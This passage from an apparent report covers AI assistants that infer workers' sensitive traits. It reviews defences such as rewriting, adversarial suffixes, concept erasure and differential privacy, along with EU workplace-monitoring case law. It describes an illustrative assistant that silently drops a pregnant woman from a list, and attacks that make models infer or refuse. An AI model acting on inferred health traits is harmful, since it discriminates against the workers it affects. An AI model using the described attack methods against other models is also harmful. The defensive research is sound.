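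Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, calculated how much a guesser can always learn in this way. Suppose the guesser knows some permitted facts about an employee, such as the job title, and wants to know a hidden one with G possible values. The best strategy is to name the value that is most common among people with the same permitted facts. If this is right for a share p of employees, the guesser's advantage is

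(p − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G)

The advantage is 0 for random guesses and 1 for guesses that are always right. In an invented company with two salary bands, half the staff are engineers and half are clerks. The upper band includes 90% of the engineers, and the lower band includes 80% of the clerks. Someone who guesses salary bands from job titles alone is right 85% of the time, even if every salary is deleted from the system, so the advantage is (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.7.

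The equivalent for messages is software that masks names, places and other identifying details. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Microsoft's Azure masking tool on posts in the style of Reddit and had a language model guess eight traits of the writers. Masking cut the model's accuracy from 65% to 41%. Accuracy fell sharply for location (59% to 10%) but much less for gender (89% to 79%), and it rose slightly for income. Masking also left gaps in the text, which scored only 37% for readability.

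### Rewriting text to remove clues

A language model can instead rewrite a message to remove the clues while keeping the rest natural. *AgentDoxx* (2026) summarizes the main methods. One uses a simulated attacker to guess the writer's traits, changes whatever gave them away, and repeats. Another rewrites the text to suggest false traits.

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) extended the simulated-attacker method with a defense called TRACE, which they tested against the attack introduced by Staab and colleagues. TRACE first picks out the words that a small open model weights most heavily when guessing a trait. The attacking model then writes out its reasoning step by step, quoting its evidence. A rewriting model uses both the words and the reasoning to make the revealing details more general. The cycle runs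 up to five times. In one example, "a bloke in Montreal" became "a person in a city", and the attacker's guess changed from male to female.

Yan and colleagues developed a second defense, RPS, which adds a short string of characters to the text without otherwise changing it. A random search finds a string that makes the attacking model begin its answer with a refusal, such as "I cannot". The search requires the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, so Yan and colleagues could use it only on open models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on a set of artificial comments.

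| Attacking model | No defense | Rewriting | Rewriting and added string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 53.7% | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 57.1% | 18.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 26.7% | Not possible |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 23.8% | Not possible |

An older rewriting method did about as well against GPT-4o on these comments (25.7%), though TRACE was clearly better on a second data set. Rewriting also made the texts somewhat less useful. TRACE's texts scored 81% in one setup and 87% in another when a language model rated them on meaning, readability and invented details.

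Some traits were much easier to hide than others. With Llama2-13B as the attacker, rewriting cut accuracy from 74% to 7% for location and from 79% to 53% for gender, but only from 51% to 41% for income. If the test included about as many men as women, 53% is barely better than chance, though Yan and colleagues present it as a sign that rewriting is not enough.

The added string is easier to defeat. On texts with only this protection, Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 0% to 34% when GPT-4o first cleaned up anything that looked odd, and Llama2-7B's rose from 2% to 24%. The string leaves all the clues in the text and only makes a model less likely to state an answer.

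Rewriting can also spoil the message. Shen and colleagues therefore remove only the clues that are irrelevant to the writer's purpose. Their system, IntentAnony, first identifies why the person is writing, for example to share information or to socialize. For each trait, it lists the clues that together support a guess. It then uses the writer's purpose to decide how much of the trait the text may reveal, on a five-level scale from minimal changes to complete removal. Finally, a language model rewrites or removes the clues that exceed the limit. If a worker mentions a bad stomach when she asks to move a meeting, such a system might keep the request and drop the symptom.

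Shen and colleagues used a strong language model to infer personal traits from the rewritten posts. Its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 35.3% on one data set and from 60.7% to 41.0% on another. The rewritten posts scored 92.3% for usefulness on both, where the original text counts as 100%. The older simulated-attacker method lowered accuracy further on the second data set, to 33.4%, but usefulness there was only 72.1%. Two of the five usefulness scores measure how closely the wording matches the original, which favors methods that change little. On the first data set, the model still identified gender 73% of the time, and its accuracy for income did not fall. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee protection in the worst case.

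Neither study included health or pregnancy among its eight traits, and neither used office messages. Even with better rewriting, the software would have to recognize a trait before hiding it, so the defense itself makes the inference. Running the software on the worker's own device can keep the original message from her employer, but if it runs on the employer's server, the company holds both the original and a list of what it reveals.

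### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's record barely changes the published result of an analysis. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it for a randomized analysis K and any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. For every set R of possible results,

Pr[K(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ R]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so a result that has a 10% chance without a worker's record has at most about an 11% chance with it. A standard method for counts is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, each count is typically off by about two, which would obscure the one-woman difference that exposed the newcomer in the Castlight example. The protection weakens with more reports because a reader can average out the noise.

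The guarantee does not cover conclusions about a person from general patterns. In Dwork's standard example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker named Mary has to pay higher insurance premiums as a result. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part in the study, so differential privacy has not failed. (The finding may also help her, by persuading her to quit.)

An employer could train a model with full differential privacy on the records of thousands of former employees. The model might learn that monthly morning appointments and a search about parental pay often come before maternity leave. If the employer applies the model to a woman in the finance department, the guarantee protects the former employees but not her, because the prediction comes from her own calendar and a pattern in other people's records.

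Researchers disagree about whether such a prediction violates privacy. In 2021, a team used US census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. The predictions appeared as accurate with differentially private data as with ordinary data, and the team concluded that differential privacy might not protect everyone's privacy. Ten experts, including Dwork, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that such predictions express a relationship in the population, and that objecting to them "is to define science to be a privacy attack." Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, point out that an accurate inference from other people's records can still disclose a private fact.

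An employer who applies a published pattern to a worker's calendar may learn that she is pregnant. Publishing the pattern is different from exposing someone's record, but she has much the same reason to object as if a manager had read her medical file. *QuanText* notes that differential privacy also does little to hide facts about a whole group, such as the share of female staff likely to become pregnant.

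Some researchers apply differential privacy to each message before it leaves the writer's device. The guarantee then has to hold for any two messages, so a reader should hardly be able to tell a request to move a meeting from a complaint, which defeats the purpose of most messages. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) compared six such methods on a text that began "I've only used it once and it helped!" With ε at 10, one method returned nothing and another returned "I am being used by Asos." With ε at 1,000, one method kept the text almost unchanged, but a bound of e^1,000 is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

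To keep text useful, *DP-IPI* (2026) rewrites only the details that could indirectly identify a person. In a test on hospital admission notes, the rewritten notes were about as useful as the originals. But an employer already knows whose records it holds. The worker wants to hide the medical content, most of which this method leaves in place.

### Erasing a concept from a model

Concept erasure changes a model's activations so that a classifier can no longer recover a trait from them. It is the most direct attempt to stop a model from inferring the trait.

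Linear methods remove the directions in the activations that correlate with the trait. This protects against simple probes such as logistic regression, but a more flexible classifier may still infer the trait. Suppose two activations are both 1 or both −1 for every man, while one is 1 and the other is −1 for every woman. No weighted sum of the two numbers reliably separates men from women, but their product is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman.

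Nonlinear methods are designed to remove such patterns too. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the trait became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the activations, though discarding dimensions can also remove useful information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a method designed to remove only the trait. An encoder turns the activations into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the code and the person's trait. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations and any statistical link between the code and the trait. Since the decoder receives the trait separately, the code can leave it out and keep everything else.

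One test of this erasure method used biographies and activations from BERT, an older language model. After erasure, a classifier identified the person's gender about 56% of the time, roughly chance, and picked the right profession out of 28 about 74% of the time. At a similar level of erasure, the best earlier method allowed only 56% to 61% accuracy for profession. With a Llama model, accuracy for profession was 81%, but the classifier still identified gender about 63% of the time.

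The method learns from examples labeled with the trait, so an employer that wanted to erase information about pregnancy from an assistant would need records of who had been pregnant. The theory also assumes that the trait is independent of the information worth keeping. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that if the two are entangled, no method can remove all of one and preserve all of the other. Pregnancy and the need for someone to cover a job are entangled in this way.

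### What a useful forecast must reveal

Information theory gives this limit a general form. Let S be a sensitive trait, Z the stored data and Y an output that a system computes from Z alone. Then

I(S;Z) ≥ I(S;Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if the two are independent. Processing data cannot add information about S, so anything that Y reveals about S must already be in Z. If an output is useful because it depends on something linked to the trait, nobody can remove every trace of the trait from the data and still compute that output.

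Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 staff will need cover next quarter, 20 of them for maternity leave. A perfect forecast would list those 50 names without the reasons.

| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maternity leave | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Other reason for cover | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| No cover needed | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A manager who knows only the totals would give any employee a 2% chance of taking maternity leave. The list raises that chance to 20/50, or 40%, for each person named on it and lowers it to zero for everyone else. The average uncertainty about whether an employee will take maternity leave falls from 0.141 to 0.049 bits, a reduction of about two-thirds. The stored data must contain at least that much information, even if the word "pregnancy" appears nowhere in them.

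If an engineer removed all of this information, women about to take maternity leave would be no more likely than anyone else to appear on the list. A list of 50 names would then include, on average, only one of the 20, and the company would have no cover planned for the other 19.

The company could ask only how many workers will need cover, without names. A forecast of 50 reveals almost nothing about any individual and may be enough to set a budget for temporary staff. To arrange cover for particular workers, the company could wait until they give notice of their leave. Many other tasks do not raise the problem. For example, an assistant can correct a worker's spelling without any data about her health.

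The model may learn only that certain calendars tend to come before long absences. The inequality does not show that it must also represent pregnancy to make the forecast. Even if it doesn't, the manager who reads the list can still infer pregnancy.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Even if the data contain clues to sensitive traits, a company can train or instruct a model not to disclose what it infers. General safety training is unlikely to be enough. Yan and colleagues note that a request to guess someone's age or income looks harmless and does not trigger the refusals that a request for bomb-making instructions would.

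Huang and colleagues ran their test of routine replies with and without the instruction to share only the personal details the recipient needed. The table shows how often the assistant named the sensitive trait and how often another model could guess it from the reply.

| Model | Named the trait: ordinary prompt | Named the trait: with instruction | Guessable: ordinary prompt | Guessable: with instruction |
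|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

The instruction greatly reduced open disclosure and lowered the share of replies that met all the user's relevant needs by at most 2.3 percentage points. The instruction was less effective at removing clues, and more reasoning did not solve the problem. With the instruction in place, the trait could be guessed from GPT-6.1-Sol's replies in 28.6% of cases at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 25.2% at the medium one.

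Training can also help. Fazlija and colleagues trained small models to follow a company's access rules, answering authorized employees and refusing others. This improved performance by up to 21.7% and largely preserved the models' other abilities. Such rules suit facts already on file, like a salary, but are harder to apply to a pregnancy the model has inferred from a calendar, because the company may have no rule about who can see it.

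An assistant's refusal to answer can itself be a clue to a sensitive trait. If the assistant discusses most team members' plans for the autumn but declines to discuss one woman's, her manager may guess why. To avoid this, it would have to give the same refusal for everyone.

Nor does refusing to state a trait prevent a model from acting on it, as the assistant in the finance department did.

### Filtering what memory stores

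A model cannot use a record it never receives, so an assistant could either decline to save sensitive notes or save them and retrieve only what a task needs. Huang and colleagues recommend filtering by need but did not test it as a defense. Their preparatory work suggests that it may be feasible for simple tasks. They asked three models whether each of the users' stored constraints, such as a dietary rule, mattered for tasks such as booking a hotel. All three agreed on 94.5% of the 660 combinations of constraint and task.

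A filter that looks for the names of conditions would miss records that describe a person's circumstances without naming the condition. With the privacy instruction in place, such records led to a correct first guess in 20.6% of cases for GPT-6.1-Sol, compared with 14.0% for an explicit note such as "The person has type 1 diabetes." Huang and colleagues suggest that the details give a condition more ways to influence a reply.

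Notes that are harmless individually can also reveal a sensitive trait when combined. *CAMP* (2026) tries to address this by masking information across a whole conversation instead of message by message. In the example of the man in the purchasing department, four dull records together suggested diabetes. Under the simpler assumptions in that example, with no athletes among the staff, one record raises the chance that he has diabetes from 0.5% to about 3%, two raise it to 15%, three to 52% and all four to 87%. A filter that checked each record separately, and blocked any that pointed to an illness with a probability above 10%, would let all four through. A filter that considered them together would have to estimate whether he had diabetes, which is the inference it is meant to prevent.

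Strict filters also make the assistant less helpful. If the assistant can't use the fact that a worker needs a fridge, he has to mention it before every trip. Huang and colleagues propose that the assistant warn the user when a reply might reveal something sensitive, and send it only with the user's approval.

### Separating the worker's data from the employer's access

Another approach allows the inference but hides it from the employer. A worker's assistant could store its records and guesses on a device or in an account that the company cannot read, while her manager's assistant uses only data that managers are allowed to see. The manager's assistant could then neither state nor act on anything in her private records. An auditor could test this from outside by planting a distinctive false fact in those records and checking whether it affects any answer to the manager.

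Separating the data works best before the model reads any of it. In the system that Fazlija and colleagues analyze, the model retrieves documents and drafts an answer before a filter applies the access rules for the person asking. The filter can remove a salary from the draft, but it may not detect that the draft passes over a pregnant worker.

Copies of the data can also defeat the separation. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) warns that prompts, uploaded documents, retrieved passages and conversation logs may contain sensitive information, even if nobody trains a model on them. An employer who can read the assistant's logs can see that a worker asked about parental pay.

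Even perfect separation leaves the employer with its own data. In the salary example, the guesser never saw a salary and still had an advantage of 0.7. The woman in the finance department could keep her conversations with the assistant private, but her colleagues need to know when she is busy. Her calendar can reveal a regular monthly appointment even if it hides the title. The personnel department would still know about her absences. She would gain control over the rest. Her assistant could work out that she was pregnant, remind her of the deadline for the leave form, and send nothing to her manager until she told it to.

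## European rulings on monitoring and on inferred data

A private account for her AI assistant protects a worker only if her employer chooses to provide one or the law requires it. In Europe, two courts have made most of the relevant law. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on how employers may monitor staff under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries. The Court of Justice of the EU, which interprets EU law, including the GDPR, has ruled on when ordinary data count as sensitive.

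### Messages and hidden cameras

A Romanian company asked Bogdan Mihai Bărbulescu, one of its sales engineers, to open a Yahoo Messenger account for work (Chatzinikolaou, 2017). The company banned private use of its computers, and in July 2007 it recorded his messages for just over a week. When he denied using the account privately, it showed him a 45-page transcript that included exchanges with his brother and his fiancée about his health and sex life. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

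In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears the court's most important cases, found by 11 votes to six that Romania had violated an employee's right to private life and correspondence (European Court of Human Rights' *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017)). The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, not companies, so the violation was the Romanian courts' failure to protect him. The judges accepted that an employer can restrict private messages at work, but held that its rules cannot eliminate private life there. They also listed six factors that national courts must weigh in such cases.

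Two years later, the court applied the same factors to cameras in *López Ribalda v. Spain*. A supermarket manager had noticed stock losses that grew to more than €24,000 in a month. The company installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones above the checkouts, and told staff only about the visible ones. It dismissed 14 employees after the hidden cameras showed thefts. Five of them took their case to the court and lost by 14 votes to three.

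| What a national court must weigh | Bărbulescu's messages | The supermarket's hidden cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the employer gave clear notice in advance | It had not told him how far the monitoring went or that it might read his messages | It had mentioned only the visible cameras |
| How much it monitored, for how long, and who saw the results | The full content of his messages, in real time, for over a week | Checkouts in public view, for ten days, with few viewers |
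| Whether it had a legitimate reason (reading content requires a stronger one) | General risks, such as damage to its computers | Large losses and suspicion of several employees |
| Whether a less intrusive method would have worked | The Romanian courts did not examine this | Probably not, since a warning could have defeated the purpose |
| What happened to the worker, and whether the employer kept to its stated aim | Dismissal, which the Romanian courts did not properly weigh | Dismissal, but the company used the footage only to trace the losses |
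| Whether there were safeguards, especially against reading content without warning | The company read his messages before he knew it could | The workers could have complained under data protection law but did not |

The employers gave inadequate notice in both cases, so notice alone did not decide the outcome. CGLJ's *European Court Holds Secret Surveillance Did Not Violate Employees' Privacy* (2019) points to the "weighty justification" the court found for the secret cameras and to the workers' failure to use their data protection remedies. But the court warned that the slightest suspicion of theft would not be enough to justify covert filming.

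A secret system for predicting resignations, like HP's in 2011, would do badly on most of these factors, partly because HP did not suspect the workers it scored of anything. The factors are less helpful for a system that never reads messages, because the court treats monitoring the flow of messages as less intrusive than reading them. Yet Gloor and colleagues found signs of a coming resignation using only the senders, recipients and times of emails.

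### When ordinary data reveal a sensitive trait

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, any use of personal data needs one of six legal grounds. Employers often justify monitoring on the ground of "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their needs against the worker's rights. Article 9 also bans processing special category data unless an exception applies, and an employer's legitimate interests are not an exception. If a calendar counts as special category data, the employer therefore needs an Article 9 exception as well as an Article 6 ground.

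The leading case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law, not employers' software. The law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the declarant's spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could often deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

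The Court of Justice of the EU began with the wording of Article 9, which covers data "revealing" some traits, such as political opinions, but data "concerning" others, such as health and sexual orientation. "Revealing" easily includes traits that a reader has to infer, while "concerning" seems to require a more direct link between the data and the trait. Read literally, the law might therefore protect inferred political opinions but not inferred illnesses.

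In August 2022 the court rejected that distinction and ruled that publishing data from which readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation was processing of special category data. It reasoned that the GDPR defines data concerning health as data that "reveal" information about a person's health, and that Article 9 is meant to give stronger protection where processing can do the most harm to private life. If the article did not cover indirect disclosure, anyone could avoid the rules by publishing details that reveal a trait instead of stating it. The court also noted that the published details, combined, could give a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life.

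In 2023 the court extended this reasoning in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21) over data about the websites and apps that people use. It said the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The 49 workers whom the imaginary pregnancy detector wrongly flagged would therefore have the same protection as the 16 who were pregnant, and an employer could not defend itself by saying it never meant to detect pregnancies.

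The next case concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued because customers had not consented to the use of their health data. The medicines were available without a prescription, so a customer might have been buying them for somebody else. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) that the orders were health data even though the medicines were only probably for the customer, and that the seller had to ask for explicit consent. The Advocate General, an adviser to the court, had thought that orders like these allowed only hypothetical conclusions about anyone's health.

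Of the five traits that matter most here, illness, pregnancy and disability clearly fall under Article 9. Mood does if it reveals something about mental health, but passing irritation probably does not. Article 9 does not cover an intention to resign, so a resignation score gets the stricter protection only if it also reveals something the article does cover, such as an illness behind a worker's absences.

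### Does everything become sensitive?

Business lawyers soon pointed out how much data these rulings could cover. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* says the court chose to interpret the GDPR "very broadly" in C-184/20, and Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* says C-21/23 confirmed that approach. In an office, a lunch order without pork may suggest a religion, a request for a special chair may suggest a back problem, and calendar entries may suggest many other sensitive traits. If all of these are special category data, an employer needs an Article 9 exception to process even routine records such as lunch orders.

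Defenders of the rulings can reply that the court required a link between an identifiable person and a sensitive fact. A medicine has a known use, so one can infer something fairly specific from an order for it, but almost nothing from an entry labeled "appt". Article 9 also has exceptions for duties under employment law and occupational medicine, so an employer may record that a worker needs a special chair if the law requires the employer to provide one.

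Another reply is that the data's status depends on what the employer does with it. In 2019 the EU's data protection regulators advised that a video of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically special category data, but becomes so if somebody processes it to deduce a sensitive trait. This rule is workable for security cameras but hard to reconcile with the later Meta ruling, under which the company's aim does not matter.

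The court has not said how probable an inference must be for Article 9 to apply. For the man in the purchasing department, one ordinary record put the chance of diabetes at about 3%. Four records put it at 87%, or at 32% once athletes on strict diets were taken into account. An inference from a pharmacy order is presumably closer to 87%. Nobody knows whether 32% would be enough, but 3% surely should not be, because that threshold would bring nearly every office record under Article 9.

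The most sensible reading, which no ruling has yet adopted, is based on the records that a system can combine. The court referred to an "intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", and a calendar that only colleagues use to arrange meetings rarely allows much of either. The same calendar can reveal much more if an assistant also reads the worker's messages and searches. On this reading, the objection is strongest for simple software and weakest for personalizing systems, which exist to draw connections.

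### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. A leaked draft would have limited the strictest protection to data that directly reveal a trait, which would have undone the ruling in C-184/20. The Commission dropped that change before publishing its proposal, but added a new exception for AI. According to a February 2026 note from the Council of the EU, the exception would apply when a company develops or operates an AI system without aiming to process sensitive data, but some "residually" remain.

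An employer could argue that this describes its assistant, since it bought the assistant to manage calendars, not to find pregnancies. However, the Commission's text set conditions that would require the company to remove any sensitive data it identified or, if that took disproportionate effort, to prevent the system from using them to produce outputs. An assistant that left a woman off a list of project leaders because of an apparent pregnancy would break the condition on outputs. The breach could go unnoticed, since an employer that never looks for sensitive data may never identify any.

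Reactions to the wider package differed. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected to special treatment for a single technology. An early Council draft removed several of the Commission's other changes, including a narrower definition of personal data. The digital rights group EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), but Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council was giving more power to the regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary.

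The Council of the EU agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). It would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests, with a right for people to object (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the Parliament and the Council will negotiate. Until they finish, the current GDPR and the court's rulings on inference apply.

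A study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposal would also weaken employees' data rights, as Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus*. It would let companies more easily refuse requests from people who want their data for reasons other than data protection. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers.

### Two fines: H&M and Amazon

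In October 2020 Hamburg's data protection regulator fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million over records it kept on several hundred employees at a service center in Nuremberg. Since at least 2014, team leaders there had held a "Welcome Back Talk" with workers returning from vacation or sick leave, even after short absences, and written down what they heard, including symptoms and diagnoses. Some managers also used casual conversations to learn about family problems and religious beliefs. Up to 50 managers could read some of the notes, and the company used them, along with detailed evaluations of people's work, to make decisions about their jobs.

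The employees found out in October 2019, when a configuration error made the notes visible across the company for a few hours. The regulator ordered H&M to freeze the network drive and received about 60 gigabytes of data. It fined the company for processing the data without a sufficient legal basis. H&M apologized and agreed to compensate the employees.

H&M's team leaders did much the same thing as an assistant that saves notes about its user, though without an algorithm. A note that a worker has "recurring stomach problems" would have resembled those in H&M's files. But a team leader had to decide to write each note, whereas an assistant can write notes about every employee without anyone making that decision.

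The Amazon case concerned activity, not conversations. Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record each item they handle. The French regulator, in CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), describes how it fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. It accepted that Amazon needed to track goods precisely, but held that three indicators went too far for the company to justify them by its legitimate interests:

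| Indicator | What it flagged, according to the regulator |
|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | A scan less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one |
| "Idle time" | A scanner inactive for ten minutes or more |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | A scanner inactive for between one and ten minutes |

The regulator also objected that Amazon kept every worker's detailed data and indicators for 31 days, when real-time data and weekly statistics would have been enough. This broke the data minimization rule, which lets a company process only the data it needs for its purpose. The rest of the decision concerned Amazon's failure to inform temporary workers properly and its badly run video surveillance.

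Amazon appealed, and on December 23, 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, cut the fine to €15 million. According to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the court found all three indicators lawful because they did not exceed what Amazon's interests required or intrude excessively on the workers' privacy, health and safety. But it agreed that keeping all of them for 31 days for a variety of purposes was unlawful.

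The regulator and the court seem to have understood the indicators differently. The regulator thought they might force a worker to justify any pause, but the court found them much narrower, as PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* explains. The speed indicator applied to only one of four types of task and was meant to catch storage errors, not to set a pace. The latency indicator covered only the time immediately around scheduled breaks. An employer that measured every short pause throughout a shift could not safely rely on this ruling.

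The storage limit may prevent more inferences than a ban on the indicators would have. A month of records could show that someone stops at about the same time in every shift, perhaps to take medicine or to pray, which neither a single long pause nor weekly totals would reveal. Neither the regulator nor the court treated the scanner data as health data. If they had followed C-184/20 and decided that the pauses could reveal an illness, Amazon's legitimate interests would not have been enough to justify the processing, however narrow the indicators were.

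### Why consent rarely helps

Explicit consent is one of the exceptions to the ban on processing special category data, so an employer might ask workers to agree to health inferences when they join. This seldom works, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a worker who refuses may worry about her next appraisal even if nobody threatens her. The EU's data protection regulators therefore consider consent problematic for most processing at work. In 2019 Greece's regulator fined the accounting firm PwC €150,000, partly for relying on its employees' consent when it was not the appropriate legal basis.

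Consent can be valid when refusing has no adverse consequences. The regulators' example is a film crew that wants to shoot in part of an office. Employees who do not want to appear can sit at equivalent desks elsewhere for the day without penalty. Consent to a wellbeing tool might also be valid if the worker chooses whether to switch it on and her employer never sees the results.

Consent must also be specific and informed, but a worker who lets an assistant read her calendar cannot know what it will infer from next month's entries. Participants in the study by Wang, Taft and colleagues could hardly judge what a model would infer even from a short text in front of them. The worker can withdraw her consent at any time, but if she does so just after becoming pregnant, the withdrawal may itself suggest that she is pregnant.

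In December 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a German dispute over personnel software (C-65/23), that an agreement between an employer and its works council must also respect the GDPR's main rules, including Article 9. An employer therefore cannot avoid those rules by having staff representatives agree on everyone's behalf.

Employers usually have to rely on a duty under employment law instead, such as arranging sick pay or adjusting a job, which limits what they may learn. The day before the Amazon ruling, Spain's Supreme Court considered when a company may dismiss a worker whom its health service has declared unfit because of a disability. According to ACA-Europe's summary, the health service must explain in detail what the worker cannot do, or how this affects the job, but not which illness she has. The employer must normally also have tried to adjust the job or offered her another.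 The same principle would let an assistant tell a manager that someone can't lift heavy boxes, without adding a guess about why.

### A conclusion that nobody writes down

In all of these cases, the investigators could read the evidence, whether it was a transcript, a list of partners' names, a pharmacy order or 60 gigabytes of notes. The rulings are fairly clear about what an employer must do with such records. It must tell workers about the monitoring in advance, except perhaps when it suspects serious wrongdoing. It must also collect no more data than it needs and be able to justify how long it keeps them.

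The law can also cover predictions expressed as scores. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR restricts, if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even if the lender makes the final decision (C-634/21). In February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who had been unable to get a €10-a-month phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of which data such a system used and how (C-203/22). A score that predicts whether a worker will resign could fall under both rulings if managers nearly always follow it and it affects the worker seriously enough.

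The assistant in the finance department produced only a list that omitted one woman's name, not a score. If she asked the company for her data, it would have to hand over her calendar entries and any notes the assistant had saved, but it could truthfully say it held no record of a suspected pregnancy. The court has held that written opinions about a person can be personal data. It has not considered whether numbers that a model computes about a person and discards a moment later can be personal data too.

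A regulator might not need to answer that question. The assistant certainly processed her calendar, messages and searches, and under C-184/20 these may count as health data if together they point to a pregnancy, whatever the model did with them. The company would then need an exception to let the assistant use them to choose project leaders, and none obviously applies. This argument's weakness is that it would apply equally to an assistant that had ignored every clue.

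Other EU laws ban particular uses. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work, and the Platform Work Directive bans some inferences about platform workers. Even before the AI Act, Hungary's regulator had fined Budapest Bank under the GDPR for analyzing emotions in calls. For ordinary office assistants, the GDPR's requirement that companies be able to show they comply may be more useful. Amazon lost on the storage issue because it could not show why it needed to keep data for 31 days. A regulator could similarly ask an employer to show that its assistant recommends the same people when records that hint at a sensitive trait are removed. None of the decisions described here required such a test, although a company with access to its own assistant could run one in an afternoon.

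## The EU ban on emotion recognition at work

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can try to justify other inferences about its staff under the GDPR, but outside those exceptions it no longer has that option for emotions.

### The rule and its penalties

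The ban applies only if four conditions hold, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025): (1) someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it; (2) the system infers emotions; (3) it does so in a workplace or an educational institution; and (4) its purpose is not medical or related to safety.

The Commission interprets most of the ban's terms broadly. A vendor can break the law by selling an emotion recognition system for use at work, and an employer by using one. Emotions include satisfaction, shame and amusement, and calling anger an "angry attitude" does not avoid the ban. A workplace can be a shop, a car or a virtual space. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job candidates as well as employees.

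The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU amended the proposal before it became law in 2024, and the final text included the ban. The reasons are in *Recital 44*, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy, there are serious doubts about the science because people express emotions very differently across cultures and situations, and the systems may lead to discrimination. The Commission says the ban applies specifically to work and education because of the imbalance of power there.

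A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its global annual turnover, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. The penalties took effect on August 2, 2025, six months after the ban itself, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### Why the ban covers only biometric data

The Commission interprets the ban in Article 5(1)(f) as limited to systems that use biometric data. The article itself does not mention biometric data, and read alone it would seem to cover software that searches a worker's emails for signs of despair. The Commission relies on Article 3(39), which defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The ban does not use that term, but the Act's other rules on emotion recognition do, and the Commission argues that they should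 all have a similar scope. Recital 44 supports this reading, because it also refers to inferences from biometric data.

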